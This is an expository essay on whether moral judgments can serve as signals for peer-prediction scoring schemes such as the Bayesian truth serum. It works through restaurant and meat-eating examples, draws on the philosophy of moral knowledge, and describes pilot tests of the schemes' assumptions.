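# Whether moral judgments are signals that peer prediction can reward

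## How peer prediction pays for answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people for answers that nobody can check. Each respondent's payment depends on how her answers relate statistically to other people's answers to the same questions. Economists and computer scientists developed these methods for product reviews, peer grading and image labelling, where checking every answer would cost too much or there is no recorded fact to check against. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies one of them to training language models.

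Suppose someone has a few thousand answers to moral questions, such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient or whether it is wrong to eat meat. She wants to reward the good answers, but she has no answer key, and the people she might ask to write one disagree with each other. Peer prediction is designed to score answers without a key. Whether it suits her depends on whether a moral answer behaves like what the theory calls a signal, and on what a high score would then be evidence of. Answering both questions requires knowing what the schemes reward and what their inventors proved about them.

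Peer prediction schemes are for cases where the truth is unavailable. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such schemes and recommends none of them when answers can be checked, because comparing answers directly with the truth gives better incentives.

### Two diners and a restaurant

Ana and Ben eat at the same new restaurant on different nights. The restaurant is either good or poor, and nobody will ever announce which. A good restaurant serves a good meal 85% of the time, a poor one 45% of the time, and before eating Ana and Ben think the two kinds of restaurant equally likely. (The numbers come from an example about product quality in Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), *Eliciting Informative Feedback*.)

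A signal is what a person privately has before answering. It can be an observation, like Ana's meal, or an opinion or an attitude. The quality of the restaurant is the shared state, the hidden variable that makes the two diners' signals correlate. A bad meal lowers Ana's probability that the restaurant is good from 50% to 21%, which lowers her probability that Ben ate well from 65% to 54%. A good meal would raise her probability that Ben ate well to 71%.

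Peer prediction depends on the gap between 54% and 71%. If Ana could learn nothing about Ben's meal from her own, no payment tied to Ben's report could give her a reason to answer differently after a good meal than after a bad one. In *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, Zhang and Chen (2014) prove the general result that no scheme can make a respondent strictly prefer to report her actual signal unless different signals lead her to different expectations about the signals of others.

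The theory also relies heavily on two other assumptions, conditional independence and a common prior. Conditional independence means that once the shared state is fixed, one person's signal gives no further information about another's. If Ana knew that the restaurant was good, she would put Ben's chance of a good meal at 85% whatever she had eaten herself. The assumption would fail if they had shared a table on the night the chef was ill, because the illness, rather than the restaurant's quality, would make both their meals bad. A common prior means that all respondents start from the same beliefs, here the same 50%, 85% and 45%. If Ben thought that poor restaurants hardly existed, the same bad meal would lead him to a different forecast from Ana's, and a designer who calculated his forecast from the shared numbers would get it wrong.

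### Output agreement

The simplest scheme pays Ana 1 if her answer matches Ben's and 0 otherwise. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built an image-labelling game on this rule in 2004. Two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word.

Ana had a bad meal but thinks there is a 54% chance that Ben had a good one. If Ben reports honestly, "good" earns her 0.54 on average and "bad" earns her 0.46, so she earns more by lying. Lehmann describes a player who recognizes the animal in the picture as an Iberian lynx. Few partners will know that, so she does better to type "lynx", and the game ends up collecting guesses about what most people would say.

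Output agreement rewards honesty only if, whatever signal a person receives, she thinks her peer most likely received the same one. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) gives the example of a customer who is unhappy with a product of very high reputation. She concludes that she got a bad sample and still believes most buyers are satisfied, so the condition fails. It also fails for anyone else who knows that she is in a minority.

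A second problem remains even when the condition holds. If every diner says "good" regardless of the meal, each collects the full payment and none gains by answering differently.

### Scoring the forecast that an answer implies

Miller and colleagues, whose 2005 paper in *Management Science* gave the field its name, keep Ana's task the same but change what she earns for it. The designer, who runs the scheme, knows the three numbers about restaurants. When Ana reports "bad", the designer calculates how likely a diner who had a bad meal should think each report from Ben is, 54% for "good" and 46% for "bad", and treats those probabilities as Ana's forecast. The designer then scores the forecast against the actual report from Ben, who is called her reference rater, using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the probabilities she believes.

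Under the logarithmic rule, which is the easiest to follow, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If Ana says "bad", she gets ln(0.54) = −0.62 when Ben says "good" and ln(0.46) = −0.78 when he says "bad". If she says "good", the designer scores her on the 71% forecast instead, and she gets ln(0.71) = −0.34 or ln(0.29) = −1.24. These scores are all negative, but the designer can add a constant to make them positive.

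After a bad meal, Ana believes there is a 54% chance that Ben will report "good". Miller and colleagues use that belief to weight the possible scores, and find that an honest "bad" scores −0.69 on average and a false "good" scores −0.75. Lying makes her report more likely to match Ben's, but it lowers her average score because it commits her to a forecast more confident than her own. Ana doesn't need to calculate any of this herself, but she does have to trust that the designer does.

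The designer must know the prior and how often each kind of restaurant produces each kind of meal. For a new question, those numbers may not exist. The scheme also doesn't solve the problem of uniform answers. If every diner says "good" regardless of the meal, each earns −0.34, well above the −0.63 that honest diners average, and a diner who switches alone to "bad" gets only −0.62. If every diner says "bad" regardless, each earns −0.78, which is worse than honesty, but a diner who switches alone gets −1.24, so nobody gains by switching. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, count it among the defects of the early schemes that constant answers are stable and at least one kind pays more than the truth.

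### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without the designer's knowledge. He asks each respondent for two things, her own answer and a forecast of how everyone's answers will divide. The score for a respondent who gives answer k is

score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j · ln(y_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, ȳ_j is the geometric mean of all the forecasts for answer j, and y_j is this respondent's forecast for it. The first part, the information score, is positive when her answer is more common than people forecast and negative when it is rarer. The second part, the prediction score, is a sum over all possible answers. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

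Take a yes/no question on which 40% of respondents answer yes. Half of them forecast 16% for yes and half forecast 36%. The geometric mean for yes is √(0.16 × 0.36) = 24%, and for no it is √(0.84 × 0.64) = 73%. Then

- yes earns ln(0.40/0.24) = 0.51;
- no earns ln(0.60/0.73) = −0.20.

"Yes" is rewarded even though fewer respondents chose it. For the forecasts, a respondent who said 36% loses only 0.003, while one who said 16% loses 0.16.

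The 24% and the 73% add up to less than 100% because they are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages whenever the forecasts differ. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* notes that a spread in the forecasts therefore raises the information score of every answer.

The formula rewards honesty because a respondent who reasons by Bayes' rule treats her own opinion as a sample of one. Ana, after her bad meal, expects 54% of diners to have eaten well, while a diner with a good meal expects 71%. Each kind of diner thinks her own experience is more common than the other kind does, so each expects the pooled forecast to underestimate her own answer. With the restaurant numbers and a very large crowd of honest diners, Ana can expect an information score of about 0.15 for "bad" and −0.19 for "good". She still thinks that most diners ate well, so under output agreement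 she would expect to score higher by lying. The truth serum removes that incentive, which is what Prelec means when he claims that his adjustment "removes all bias in favor of consensus".

The proof assumes that respondents update by Bayes' rule from the same prior and care only about their score, according to Prelec (2019) in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*. It also assumes that people with different opinions form different expectations about the population, and that the sample is infinitely large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* restates two conditions that Prelec had already identified as shrinking the advantage of honesty towards zero. The first is public information about how opinion divides, since a respondent who has read the poll learns nothing about the population from her own view. The second is that respondents give the same answer for different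 reasons.

### Agreement beyond what chance would give

If respondents answer many questions, the designer can drop the forecasts as well. Dasgupta and Ghosh start from output agreement and subtract the agreement that would have come about anyway. Let Ana and Ben each review a number of restaurants, with one in common. For the common one,

payment = A − B, where B = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A is 1 if Ana and Ben agree about the restaurant they both reviewed and 0 if they do not. The share of "good" among Ana's reviews of other restaurants is a, and b is the share of "good" among Ben's reviews of restaurants that Ana did not review. B is therefore how often they would agree if each answered at random, Ana saying "good" with probability a and Ben with probability b.

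With the same restaurant numbers, Ana and Ben agree 62.5% of the time if both answer honestly, so A averages 0.625. Each says "good" 65% of the time, so B averages 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and the payment averages 0.08. If both always say "good", A and B are both 1 and they earn nothing. If Ana always says "good" while Ben stays honest, A and B both average 0.65, so she earns nothing on average. Tossing a coin also earns nothing on average, even if the coin is biased to give "good" 65% of the time.

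The expected payment has a compact form when each respondent is equally reliable in both states. Let p be the chance that her signal matches the state, and define the strength of her signal as s = 2p − 1, so that 0 is noise and 1 is perfect. If P is the prior probability of one of the two states, two honest respondents earn on average

2 · s_Ana · s_Ben · P(1 − P)

(Dasgupta and Ghosh's printed version lacks the factor of 2, which changes only the scale of the payment.) Two respondents who are each right 80% of the time each have a strength of 0.6, and they earn 0.18 per shared question if both answers are equally likely. Since the two strengths multiply, a respondent with an informative peer earns more the more carefully she examines the question. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the payment to reward this effort because they had in mind crowdworkers who could avoid it by declaring every image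 clean.

Full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that the questions are yes/no and all have the same prior, and that respondents are right at least half the time when they try.

In 2019, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed a common principle behind payments of this sort. As *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the designer should pay according to a measure of mutual information, which is a number computed from the joint distribution of two people's answers. The measure is zero when the answers are independent, and it never rises when either person garbles her answers, whether by adding noise or by lumping distinct answers together. So nobody can raise her expected payment by degrading what she knows before reporting it, even if her peers are degrading theirs.

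The best-known measure, Shannon's, satisfies both conditions, but no finite number of questions yields an unbiased estimate of it. Kong later found one that works with few questions, the determinant of the table of answer pairs. For yes/no answers it is

P(yes, yes) · P(no, no) − P(yes, no) · P(no, yes)

taken without its sign. For Ana and Ben it comes to 0.04, half the average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. The payment itself estimates the square of this number. Aznag and colleagues show that with a fixed set of three or fewer shared questions no payment of the mutual-information kind exists except paying nothing. With four or five yes/no questions, Kong's determinant is the only one, up to scale. From six on, there are others.

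### What the theorems guarantee

For each scheme, there is a proof that if everyone else reports truthfully and the assumptions hold, a respondent does best on average by reporting truthfully too. This makes truthful reporting a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own behaviour, given what they know.

These schemes usually have several equilibria. The cases above include diners who all say "good" under output agreement, and diners who all say "good" or all say "bad" under Miller and colleagues' method. For the truth serum, Prelec proves that honesty is the only strict equilibrium, up to relabelling. "Strict" excludes equilibria in which a respondent could change strategy without lowering their expected score. "Up to relabelling" means that a population in which everybody swaps yes and no, including in their forecasts, scores exactly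 as well as an honest one. The same swap leaves payments unchanged under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, where honesty is tied for the best-paid equilibrium. A designer will rarely need to worry about a whole population lying in unison. Respondents are more likely to all give the same answer out of laziness, and the schemes differ a good deal in how well they deal with this.

Recent theory has mostly narrowed these guarantees. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, drop the assumption that people's signals come in the same few categories as the answers. In their model, each respondent has a graded impression, made up of a shared component and personal noise, and must say "high" or "low" according to a cutoff that the designer announces. Under output agreement with a cutoff of 0.1, a respondent whose impression is 0.11 should say "high". But she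 thinks it only 48% likely that her peer is above the cutoff, so she says "low". Others just above the cutoff do the same, which effectively raises it and gives respondents a little further up the same reason to switch, until everyone says "low". Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, Kong's determinant and a version of the truth serum for small groups do better. In many cases, though, each has only one workable cutoff, which the designer cannot choose because it is determined by the structure of people's information. Moral opinions often come in degrees, so a yes/no question about whether an act is wrong faces the same difficulty.

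The strongest theorems about many-question schemes assume that each respondent applies one rule to every question separately. People who see the whole batch can do otherwise, as when a grader makes sure not to fail everybody. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, drops this assumption for Kong's determinant scheme and finds that honesty remains a best response so long as the peers treat each question by the same rule. The stronger results fail. In his counterexample, two respondents face four yes/no questions on which they always have the same signal, and yes and no are equally likely. They earn 1/4 on average if they report honestly, but 1 if both write yes, no, yes, no without looking at the questions.

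Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) observe in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual theorems concern only expected scores, and so assume that respondents value every extra point equally. A worker who gets a bonus only above some threshold may instead prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of a very high one, such as always giving the rarest answer when matches on rare answers earn the most points. No existing scheme rules this out without strong assumptions about how people's signals relate. The remedies they propose, which include converting scores into lottery tickets, work but tend to make scores less responsive to the quality of the answers.

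These results are mathematical and assume ideal respondents. Lehmann finds that the evidence for these schemes increasing honesty among real respondents is limited and generally weak, largely because respondents cannot understand how their reports determine their rewards.

### Truthful reports and true ones

"Truthful" is a technical term here, and none of these theorems shows that the reports are true. Zhang and Chen define truthfulness relative to what the designer asks for. When the designer asks for signals, a respondent is truthful if she reports the signal she has. Ana is truthful if she had a bad meal and says so, even if the restaurant is excellent.

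A single unlucky meal is harmless because other diners will outvote it, but an error that diners share can go uncorrected. Suppose the diners in a town judge restaurants by portion size, and the worse kitchens there serve larger portions. Everyone reports sincerely, the reports correlate, and the scheme pays for wrong answers. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment formula, a respondent who is right only 20% of the time has a strength of −0.6. Two such respondents earn 2 × (−0.6) × (−0.6) × 0.25 = 0.18, the same as two respondents who are right 80% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume this case does not occur, and suggest screening workers beforehand to ensure that it doesn't, which requires an answer key for at least a few questions.

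Prelec's scheme comes closest to guaranteeing that it rewards the truth. Prelec shows that in the honest equilibrium, a respondent's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gives to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant. If that distribution contains enough information to determine which answer is correct, ranking people by score ranks them by how much probability they give to the correct answer. He illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. When he and his colleagues asked it, 67% of people said yes, but the group had predicted that 77% would. The correct answer, "no", was more common than predicted because the people who knew it also knew that most others would get it wrong.

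That result depends heavily on its "if". Anyone can look up the capital of Pennsylvania and see that the scheme picked the right answer. Whether the distribution of moral opinions could settle a moral question in the same way depends on what makes a moral answer correct. Philosophers disagree about that, and peer prediction would have a different role under each of three positions they hold.

According to moral realism, moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, so everyone in a society, or even everyone in the world, could be wrong about slavery.

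Constructivism is the view that moral truth depends on what reasoners would accept under a specified procedure or from a specified standpoint. On this view, a current majority can be wrong if the procedure would have led its members to a different answer.

Conventionalism is the view that a community's prevailing values and norms determine what is morally true for that community. On this view, a person can be mistaken about those norms, and the same act can be wrong in one community and permissible in another.

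## Deciding what a moral answer is a signal of

A diner's signal is her meal. When somebody asks Ana whether it is wrong to eat meat, it is less obvious what signal her answer reports. It could be an intuition, a reasoned belief, an attitude or perhaps something else.

Ana may imagine a slaughterhouse and it may simply strike her as wrong, much as a picture on a wall strikes her as crooked. Many philosophers treat such intuitions as evidence. Nissan-Rozen (2017), in *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements*, gives the example of pushing a fat man off a bridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Most people have a strong intuition that this is impermissible, and take the intuition as a reason to believe that it is. He also lists others' explanations for why such evidence misleads, which are that intuitions are emotionally loaded, that they evolved in an environment very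 different from ours, and that they may be rules of thumb that fail in unusual cases.

Or Ana may have formed a degree of belief by reasoning. She may have read about animal suffering, weighed the arguments on each side, and become 70% sure that eating meat is wrong.

The remaining possibility is that the respondent's signal is an attitude of disapproval. Simple subjectivism holds that a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitude. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, Jane calls meat-eating wrong and Eric calls it permitted. On this theory, Jane expresses the belief that she disapproves of it and Eric the belief that he doesn't, so both can be right. Non-cognitivists deny that a moral judgment is a belief at all. On their view, Jane expresses her disapproval, or some similar attitude, without describing anything.

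One person can have all three, and they can conflict. Ana may feel that nothing is wrong when she looks at a steak, conclude from the arguments that eating it is probably wrong, and disapprove of nobody who does. Her truthful answer then depends on whether the designer asks "Does this strike you as wrong?", "Is it more likely than not to be wrong?" or "Do you disapprove of it?" The truth serum assumes that each possible signal corresponds to exactly one of the available answers, and a vaguely worded moral question can easily violate that assumption.

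### What the schemes need from a signal

Peer prediction can reward truthful reports of an intuition, a belief or an attitude. Prelec lists opinions, intentions and preferences as private signals. He applies the same formula to questions with a public answer, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, and to questions about the respondent herself, such as whether she would vote for a referendum proposition. He proves that when everyone is honest, a respondent's score is a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio of her signal's actual frequency to the frequency expected from the prior, whatever the signal is about.

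Suppose that nobody in Ana's country thinks moral claims are true or false, but either 20% or 60% of people disapprove of eating meat. Ana thinks the two figures equally likely before she considers her own attitude. If she disapproves, she should think it 75% likely that the figure is 60%, and so 50% likely that Ben disapproves. If she doesn't, she should think it 33% likely that he does. That difference is enough for the truth serum to work. If the crowd is very large and everyone else answers honestly, a disapproving Ana can expect an information score of about 0.11 for answering "wrong" and −0.19 for answering "not wrong". She therefore does best to report her attitude, even though there is no moral fact for it to be about.

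A moral judgment can therefore be a signal in a weak sense, if it is informative about other people's answers, or in a strong sense, if it is evidence about what is right. The schemes need only the weak sense. Zhang and Chen require only that different signals lead to different expectations about others.

The strong sense would not be enough without the weak one either. Suppose Ana has real insight into a moral question and everyone else answers by tossing a coin. Her judgment is excellent evidence about what is right, but she can't use it to predict what her peers will say. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would pay her zero on average, because it multiplies the strengths of the two respondents' signals and her peer's signal has zero strength.

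A non-cognitivist can use peer prediction to get people to report their attitudes honestly without contradicting herself. But someone who wants to reward *good* moral answers needs moral judgments to be signals in the strong sense, and some philosophers and economists doubt that they could be.

### Hanson and his critic on moral probabilities

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that other people's moral opinions can be evidence, using a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. According to the theorem, people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain it with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose John estimates the car's age at five years and Mary at three, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on.

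Suppose John forgot everything except that he and Mary were in this situation. He would still say five, since he would know he had some good reason for saying so. Mary, after forgetting just as much, would still say three. But the two would now have identical information, so with the same prior they would have to give the same estimate, which means they could not have disagreed in the first place.

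Cowen and Hanson think this can apply to morality when people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. The people who disagree must also be able to imagine, for each side, a consistent world in which that side is right. Under these conditions, Ben's moral opinion summarizes whatever he knows that bears on the question, and Ana should treat it as evidence.

Hanson (2009), in *Enhancing our truth orientation*, also applied the theorem to moral claims. Before the chapter appeared in print, a critic responded to it on the blog Overcoming Bias in *Does the Modesty Argument Apply to Moral Claims?* The critic doubts that moral positions can be probabilities at all, and gives the example of a 0.35 probability that it is wrong to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. According to the critic, this can't mean that someone who told the lie 100 times in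 identical circumstances would do wrong 35 times, because if the lie is wrong once, it is wrong every time.

That is true, but it is also true of the capital of Pennsylvania. If someone is 35% sure that the capital is Philadelphia, the 35% describes her uncertainty about a fixed fact, not how often she expects Philadelphia to be the capital.

The critic also objects that moral claims are supposed to guide action and that probabilities can't. Two legislators who settle on 0.5 for whether a woman's right to bodily integrity outweighs a foetus's potential life can hardly pass a law making half of all abortions legal. But people can take a definite action while uncertain. An engineer who is 50% sure that a bridge will hold closes the whole bridge. In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril describe a rule that some philosophers defend for making moral decisions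 under uncertainty. Suppose eating meat has a moral value of 10 if it is permissible and −100 if it isn't, and Ana thinks the two equally likely. Under the rule, she should find eating meat as desirable as its expected value, which is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. The rule needs a numerical scale of moral value, which is a demanding requirement, but it shows that a probability of 0.5 can guide a decision.

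The critic is more convincing about how people weigh arguments. Two readers may agree that an objection counts against utilitarianism while one thinks it casts a lot of doubt and the other only a little. There is no rule for deciding between them, so it is hard to see how they could have a common prior. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that the theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a common prior.

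A commenter on the post raised what is probably the most serious difficulty, which is that a person can learn about morality from experience only if her experiences would have been different had morality been different. But the atoms in her brain obey physics, and they would do the same things whether killing was good or bad. So nothing she perceives, including her own intuitions, can be evidence either way.

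Hanson answered by pointing to his December 2006 post on "impossible worlds". Cowen and Hanson use the same idea for people who don't know all the truths of logic. There is no possible world in which 91 is prime, because 7 × 13 = 91. Someone who hasn't noticed this can still treat "91 is prime" as a state and give it some probability. If a calculator then shows her a factor, she has learned something, even though the calculator too obeys physics and could not have shown anything else.

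This refutes the idea that nobody can have evidence about a truth that could not have been otherwise, but it doesn't show that anyone has such evidence about morality. An engineer can explain why a calculator's display matches arithmetic. Hanson would need a comparable reason to think that human intuitions match the moral facts, and the appeal to impossible worlds doesn't provide one. This problem is serious for moral realists but hardly arises for conventionalists, since a community's norms plainly affect what its members think.

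The theorem would also not apply to one kind of moral disagreement. In *Truth and Human Nature*, the blogger Peter (2005) discusses Hanson's suggestion that when we and our descendants disagree about how far we should shape them, part of the cause is "moral arrogance", with at least one side overestimating its ability to know what is best. Peter accepts this, but expects some disagreement to survive even if both sides were perfectly objective about costs and benefits, because each generation wants to promote the interests of different beings. If so, a respondent's answer partly reports whose interests she wants to promote, which is not evidence about who is right.

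None of this affects the weak sense of "signal". To be paid for honesty, Ana must have a probability for how Ben will answer, which is an ordinary prediction about another person. She doesn't need a probability that eating meat is wrong, so Hanson's critic could take part in a peer prediction survey about meat without giving up the objection.

### Experiments on degrees of moral judgment

Whether people hold moral judgments in something like degrees of belief is partly an empirical question, and Cohen and colleagues ran three studies on it. They studied how sure people are that an act is wrong, which they distinguish from how wrong people think it is. For example, many people are as sure that it is wrong to lie to a friend for personal gain as that it is wrong to kill an innocent person, but they think the killing is much worse.

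The test was finite additivity, the rule that the probability of getting either of two incompatible outcomes is the sum of their separate probabilities. A guest who knows the host will serve tea or coffee, but not both, and is 70% sure of tea should be 30% sure of coffee. Desires needn't add up this way, since the guest may badly want tea and also badly want coffee.

Participants saw dilemmas with two incompatible options and rated only one option in each dilemma. They used a slider that ran from "not at all" to "very much", and the researchers converted its position to a number from 0 to 100. For each dilemma, the researchers averaged the ratings of each option, added the two averages, and measured how far the total was from 100.

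In the first study, 389 people recruited through an online panel rated beliefs and desires about matters such as whether they would travel to India or South America. Beliefs came closer to additivity than desires did, and the importance of the dilemma made no difference. The second study divided 355 people into three groups, one of which rated moral dilemmas, such as whether their country should admit refugees from Africa or send them back. The average distance from 100 was

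- 7.0 points for beliefs;
- 10.8 points for moral judgments;
- 16.6 points for desires.

Moral judgments differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. This doesn't establish that moral judgments and beliefs are alike, and when Cohen and colleagues tested that directly, the result was inconclusive. However, the model on which moral judgments resemble beliefs predicted the data about 9.6 times better than the model on which they resemble desires.

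In the third study, 717 people answered questions about 21 moral dilemmas. Even desires came closer to additivity than in the earlier studies, and the options people most wanted tended to be those that others judged most appropriate. We would expect this if people want a moral option to the extent that they think it is right.

The results are suggestive, but the test is about group averages. If 60% of a population were completely certain that the refugees should come in and 40% were completely certain that they should not, the average ratings would be 60 and 40, which add up to 100 even though nobody in the population has degrees of belief. The actual participants were not like this. Only 19% of the moral ratings in the second study were at the ends of the scale, and the pattern remained when the researchers left out ratings at the ends and in the middle. Still, nobody knows whether any single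 participant's ratings would have added up to 100.

The wording of the moral question is another problem. The question was "To what extent do you deem it appropriate" to act in a certain way, and a person could answer 60 because she is completely sure the act is moderately appropriate. Cohen and colleagues argue that the Hebrew word they used has a distinctively moral sense, but that doesn't settle whether the slider measured confidence or degree of rightness.

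Even a perfect result would not settle whether moral answers are signals in the strong sense. Some non-cognitivists explain moral confidence as a degree of belief about non-moral matters, such as how to classify an act, and those degrees of belief would also be additive. Cohen and colleagues claim only to have made things harder for non-cognitivists.

### Judgments that do not come in degrees

Some philosophers hold that moral judgments are all-or-nothing beliefs, which a person either has or lacks. Nissan-Rozen argues against them with the story of the man on the bridge and a variant in which a bystander can save the five by switching the train to a side track, where it will kill one person. About 70% of people think it permissible to switch the train and impermissible to push the man. After long reflection, Nissan-Rozen finds himself accepting both judgments and also the claim that there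 is no morally significant difference between the cases, although the three cannot all be true.

He is being irrational if beliefs are all-or-nothing, but he may not be if they come in degrees. He could give a probability of 1/3 to each of the three possibilities in which exactly two of the claims are true. Each claim then has a probability of 2/3, and the probability that all three are true is zero. He says yes to each claim when asked about them one at a time, because each is more likely true than false.

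Other moral judgments are comparative, such as that act A is morally better than act B. Most philosophers think such judgments should be transitive, so that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C should rank A above C. Nissan-Rozen argues, using a formal result, that people whose comparative judgments are all-or-nothing cannot both reason about them and keep them transitive. Degrees of belief avoid this conflict. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Every ranking she considers possible is transitive, yet she gives a probability of 2/3 to A being better than B, 2/3 to B being better than C, and 2/3 to C being better than A.

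Ana's three truthful answers form a cycle, so a designer who collects yes/no answers and discards inconsistent respondents as careless would discard an honest one.

If Nissan-Rozen is wrong and moral judgments are all-or-nothing, they could still be signals in either sense. A smoke alarm either sounds or doesn't, and the sound is evidence of fire because the alarm goes off more often when there is one. Ana's flat "yes" would likewise be evidence that eating meat is wrong if people were more inclined to say yes when it was.

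### Two people persuaded by the same argument

Moral opinions often come from arguments that people share, whereas diners each eat a separate meal. Suppose Ana and Ben both read Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". It would be wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to save a new pair of shoes, and Singer argues that there is no morally significant difference between that child and a dying child far away who could be saved for the same price. Ana and Ben are both persuaded and answer that it is wrong not to give. Their answers seem to provide only one piece of evidence, Singer's argument, so counting both answers would count it twice.

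The best reply is that the signal is the reader's reaction to the argument. Everyone reads the same public text, but Ana finds out whether it convinces her only by thinking it through, and the result could have been different. A post on Econlib makes the related point that a person should become less confident in a conclusion if an argument for it turns out to be less convincing than she expected. That makes sense only if her reaction is evidence.

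Cowen and Hanson explain why a second reader's reaction adds to the first. People's conclusions depend on their information and also on what Cowen and Hanson call their mental context, which includes their style of analysis, the assumptions they happen to make and what they have been thinking about lately. A truth-seeker who doesn't know which context is most reliable should average over as many as she can. So Ana has a reason to listen to Ben even if she has read everything he has.

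For example, suppose that a sound argument persuades 70% of careful readers and an unsound one persuades 40%, and that Ana initially thinks Singer's argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it persuades her, she should be 64% confident that it is sound. If she then learns that it persuaded Ben too, her confidence should rise to 75%, and if it didn't persuade him, it should fall to 47%. Before she learns Ben's reaction, she should think he is 59% likely to have been persuaded if she was, and 50% likely if she wasn't. Their reactions are therefore signals in both senses, even though everyone read the same pages.

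The reply depends on sound arguments persuading more people than unsound ones. Suppose instead that well-written arguments persuade 70% of readers and badly written ones 40%, and that sound arguments are no more likely to be well written than unsound ones. Ana's forecasts of Ben's answer and her payment for an honest report would be the same. But learning that the essay had persuaded a hundred careful readers would give her no more reason to think that Singer was right.

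## Checking that respondents' moral answers meet the assumptions

A designer can use a pilot survey to test whether moral answers are signals in the weak sense, because that depends only on how respondents expect one another to answer. She asks each person to answer each moral question and to forecast what share of the others will give each answer. She pays a flat fee, so nobody has a financial reason to misreport either. The data will show whether people forecast a higher share for an answer when they give it themselves, and whether people who give the same answer make similar forecasts. She will also need experiments to learn whether respondents believe that answering honestly will earn them more.

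### Whether a person's own answer raises her forecast

For a yes/no question, the designer averages the forecasts of how many others will say yes, separately for people who said yes and people who said no, and subtracts the second average from the first. In the earlier example about eating meat, people who disapprove should expect 50% of others to disapprove and people who don't should expect 33%, so the gap is 17 percentage points. The question passes if the gap is reliably above zero. Respondents don't have to think they are in the majority, so the question still passes if vegans expect 6% of people to share their view of meat and everyone else expects 3%.

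A seven-point scale is much more demanding. For each point, the people who chose it must give it a higher forecast than the people who chose any other point do, which makes 42 comparisons.

Answers to ordinary questions often meet the assumptions. In four studies, Ross, Greene and House found that people tend to see their own responses as relatively common (*The "False Consensus Effect"*, 1977). The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes one of the studies, in which researchers asked students to carry a sign around campus. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that a clear majority of other students would make the same choice as they did.

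The two groups can't both be right about the majority, which is why Ross and his colleagues called the consensus false. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that such forecasts can be sound inferences. Suppose a student initially considers every split from 0% to 100% equally likely. By Bayes' rule, her own decision should lead her to expect 67% of students to decide as she did. A student who decides the other way should expect 67% to agree with him, so at least one of them will be wrong even though both have reasoned correctly.

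Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, argue that people only appear to reason this way but rely too much on what they know about themselves. A good reasoner gives her own answer less weight as she learns more about others' answers. If the student had seen 20 others decide, her own decision should move her forecast by only about 4 points. Krueger and Clement asked people to estimate how many others would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory. The bias persisted among people who had learned about it beforehand and received feedback on the actual figures.

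The designer should care who is right, because the truth serum rewards an answer for being more common than people forecast. Suppose Ana expects 60% of people to share her view only because she projects it onto them, and she assumes everyone else forecasts 60% too. She then expects her answer to be exactly as common as people forecast, so she sees no advantage in giving it. The gap between the two groups' forecasts would not reveal this problem, but the designer can detect it by asking some respondents what they think others will forecast. Ana's estimate of other people's forecasts for her answer should be lower than her own forecast.

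Moral questions can fail to meet the assumptions in several ways. Newspapers regularly publish polls on abortion and the death penalty, and among people who have read them, the gap between the two sides' forecasts may be too small to detect. If forecasts within each side have a standard deviation of 20 points, a designer needs about 20 people on each side to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 17 points, but about 400 for a gap of 4. The gap can even be negative if people with radical moral views see those views as proof that everyone else has gone far astray.

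A vague question can also pass the check for the wrong reason. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the effect tends to be larger on questions that leave more room for interpretation. Asked whether it is wrong to lie, Ana may picture a fraudster and say yes, while Ben pictures someone hiding a surprise party and says no. Each expects most people to agree because each assumes others have the same case in mind. The gap between their predictions will be large, but it will reflect how they read the question rather than what they think about lying. A specific case, such as a doctor who lies to a dying patient about his prognosis, leaves less room for different readings.

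People may also inflate their forecasts to make an answer they have just given look normal. If so, the effect should be stronger when people answer before they forecast. According to FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, a reference page from an open-science organization, a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues found no statistical support for this prediction.

### Whether people who agree make similar forecasts

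Under a common prior, all respondents start from the same beliefs, so two people who give the same answer have learned the same thing and should make the same forecast. Real forecasts always vary, so the designer should look for differences that follow a pattern. Among people who gave the same answer, she can compare the forecasts of religious and secular respondents, or of people from different regions.

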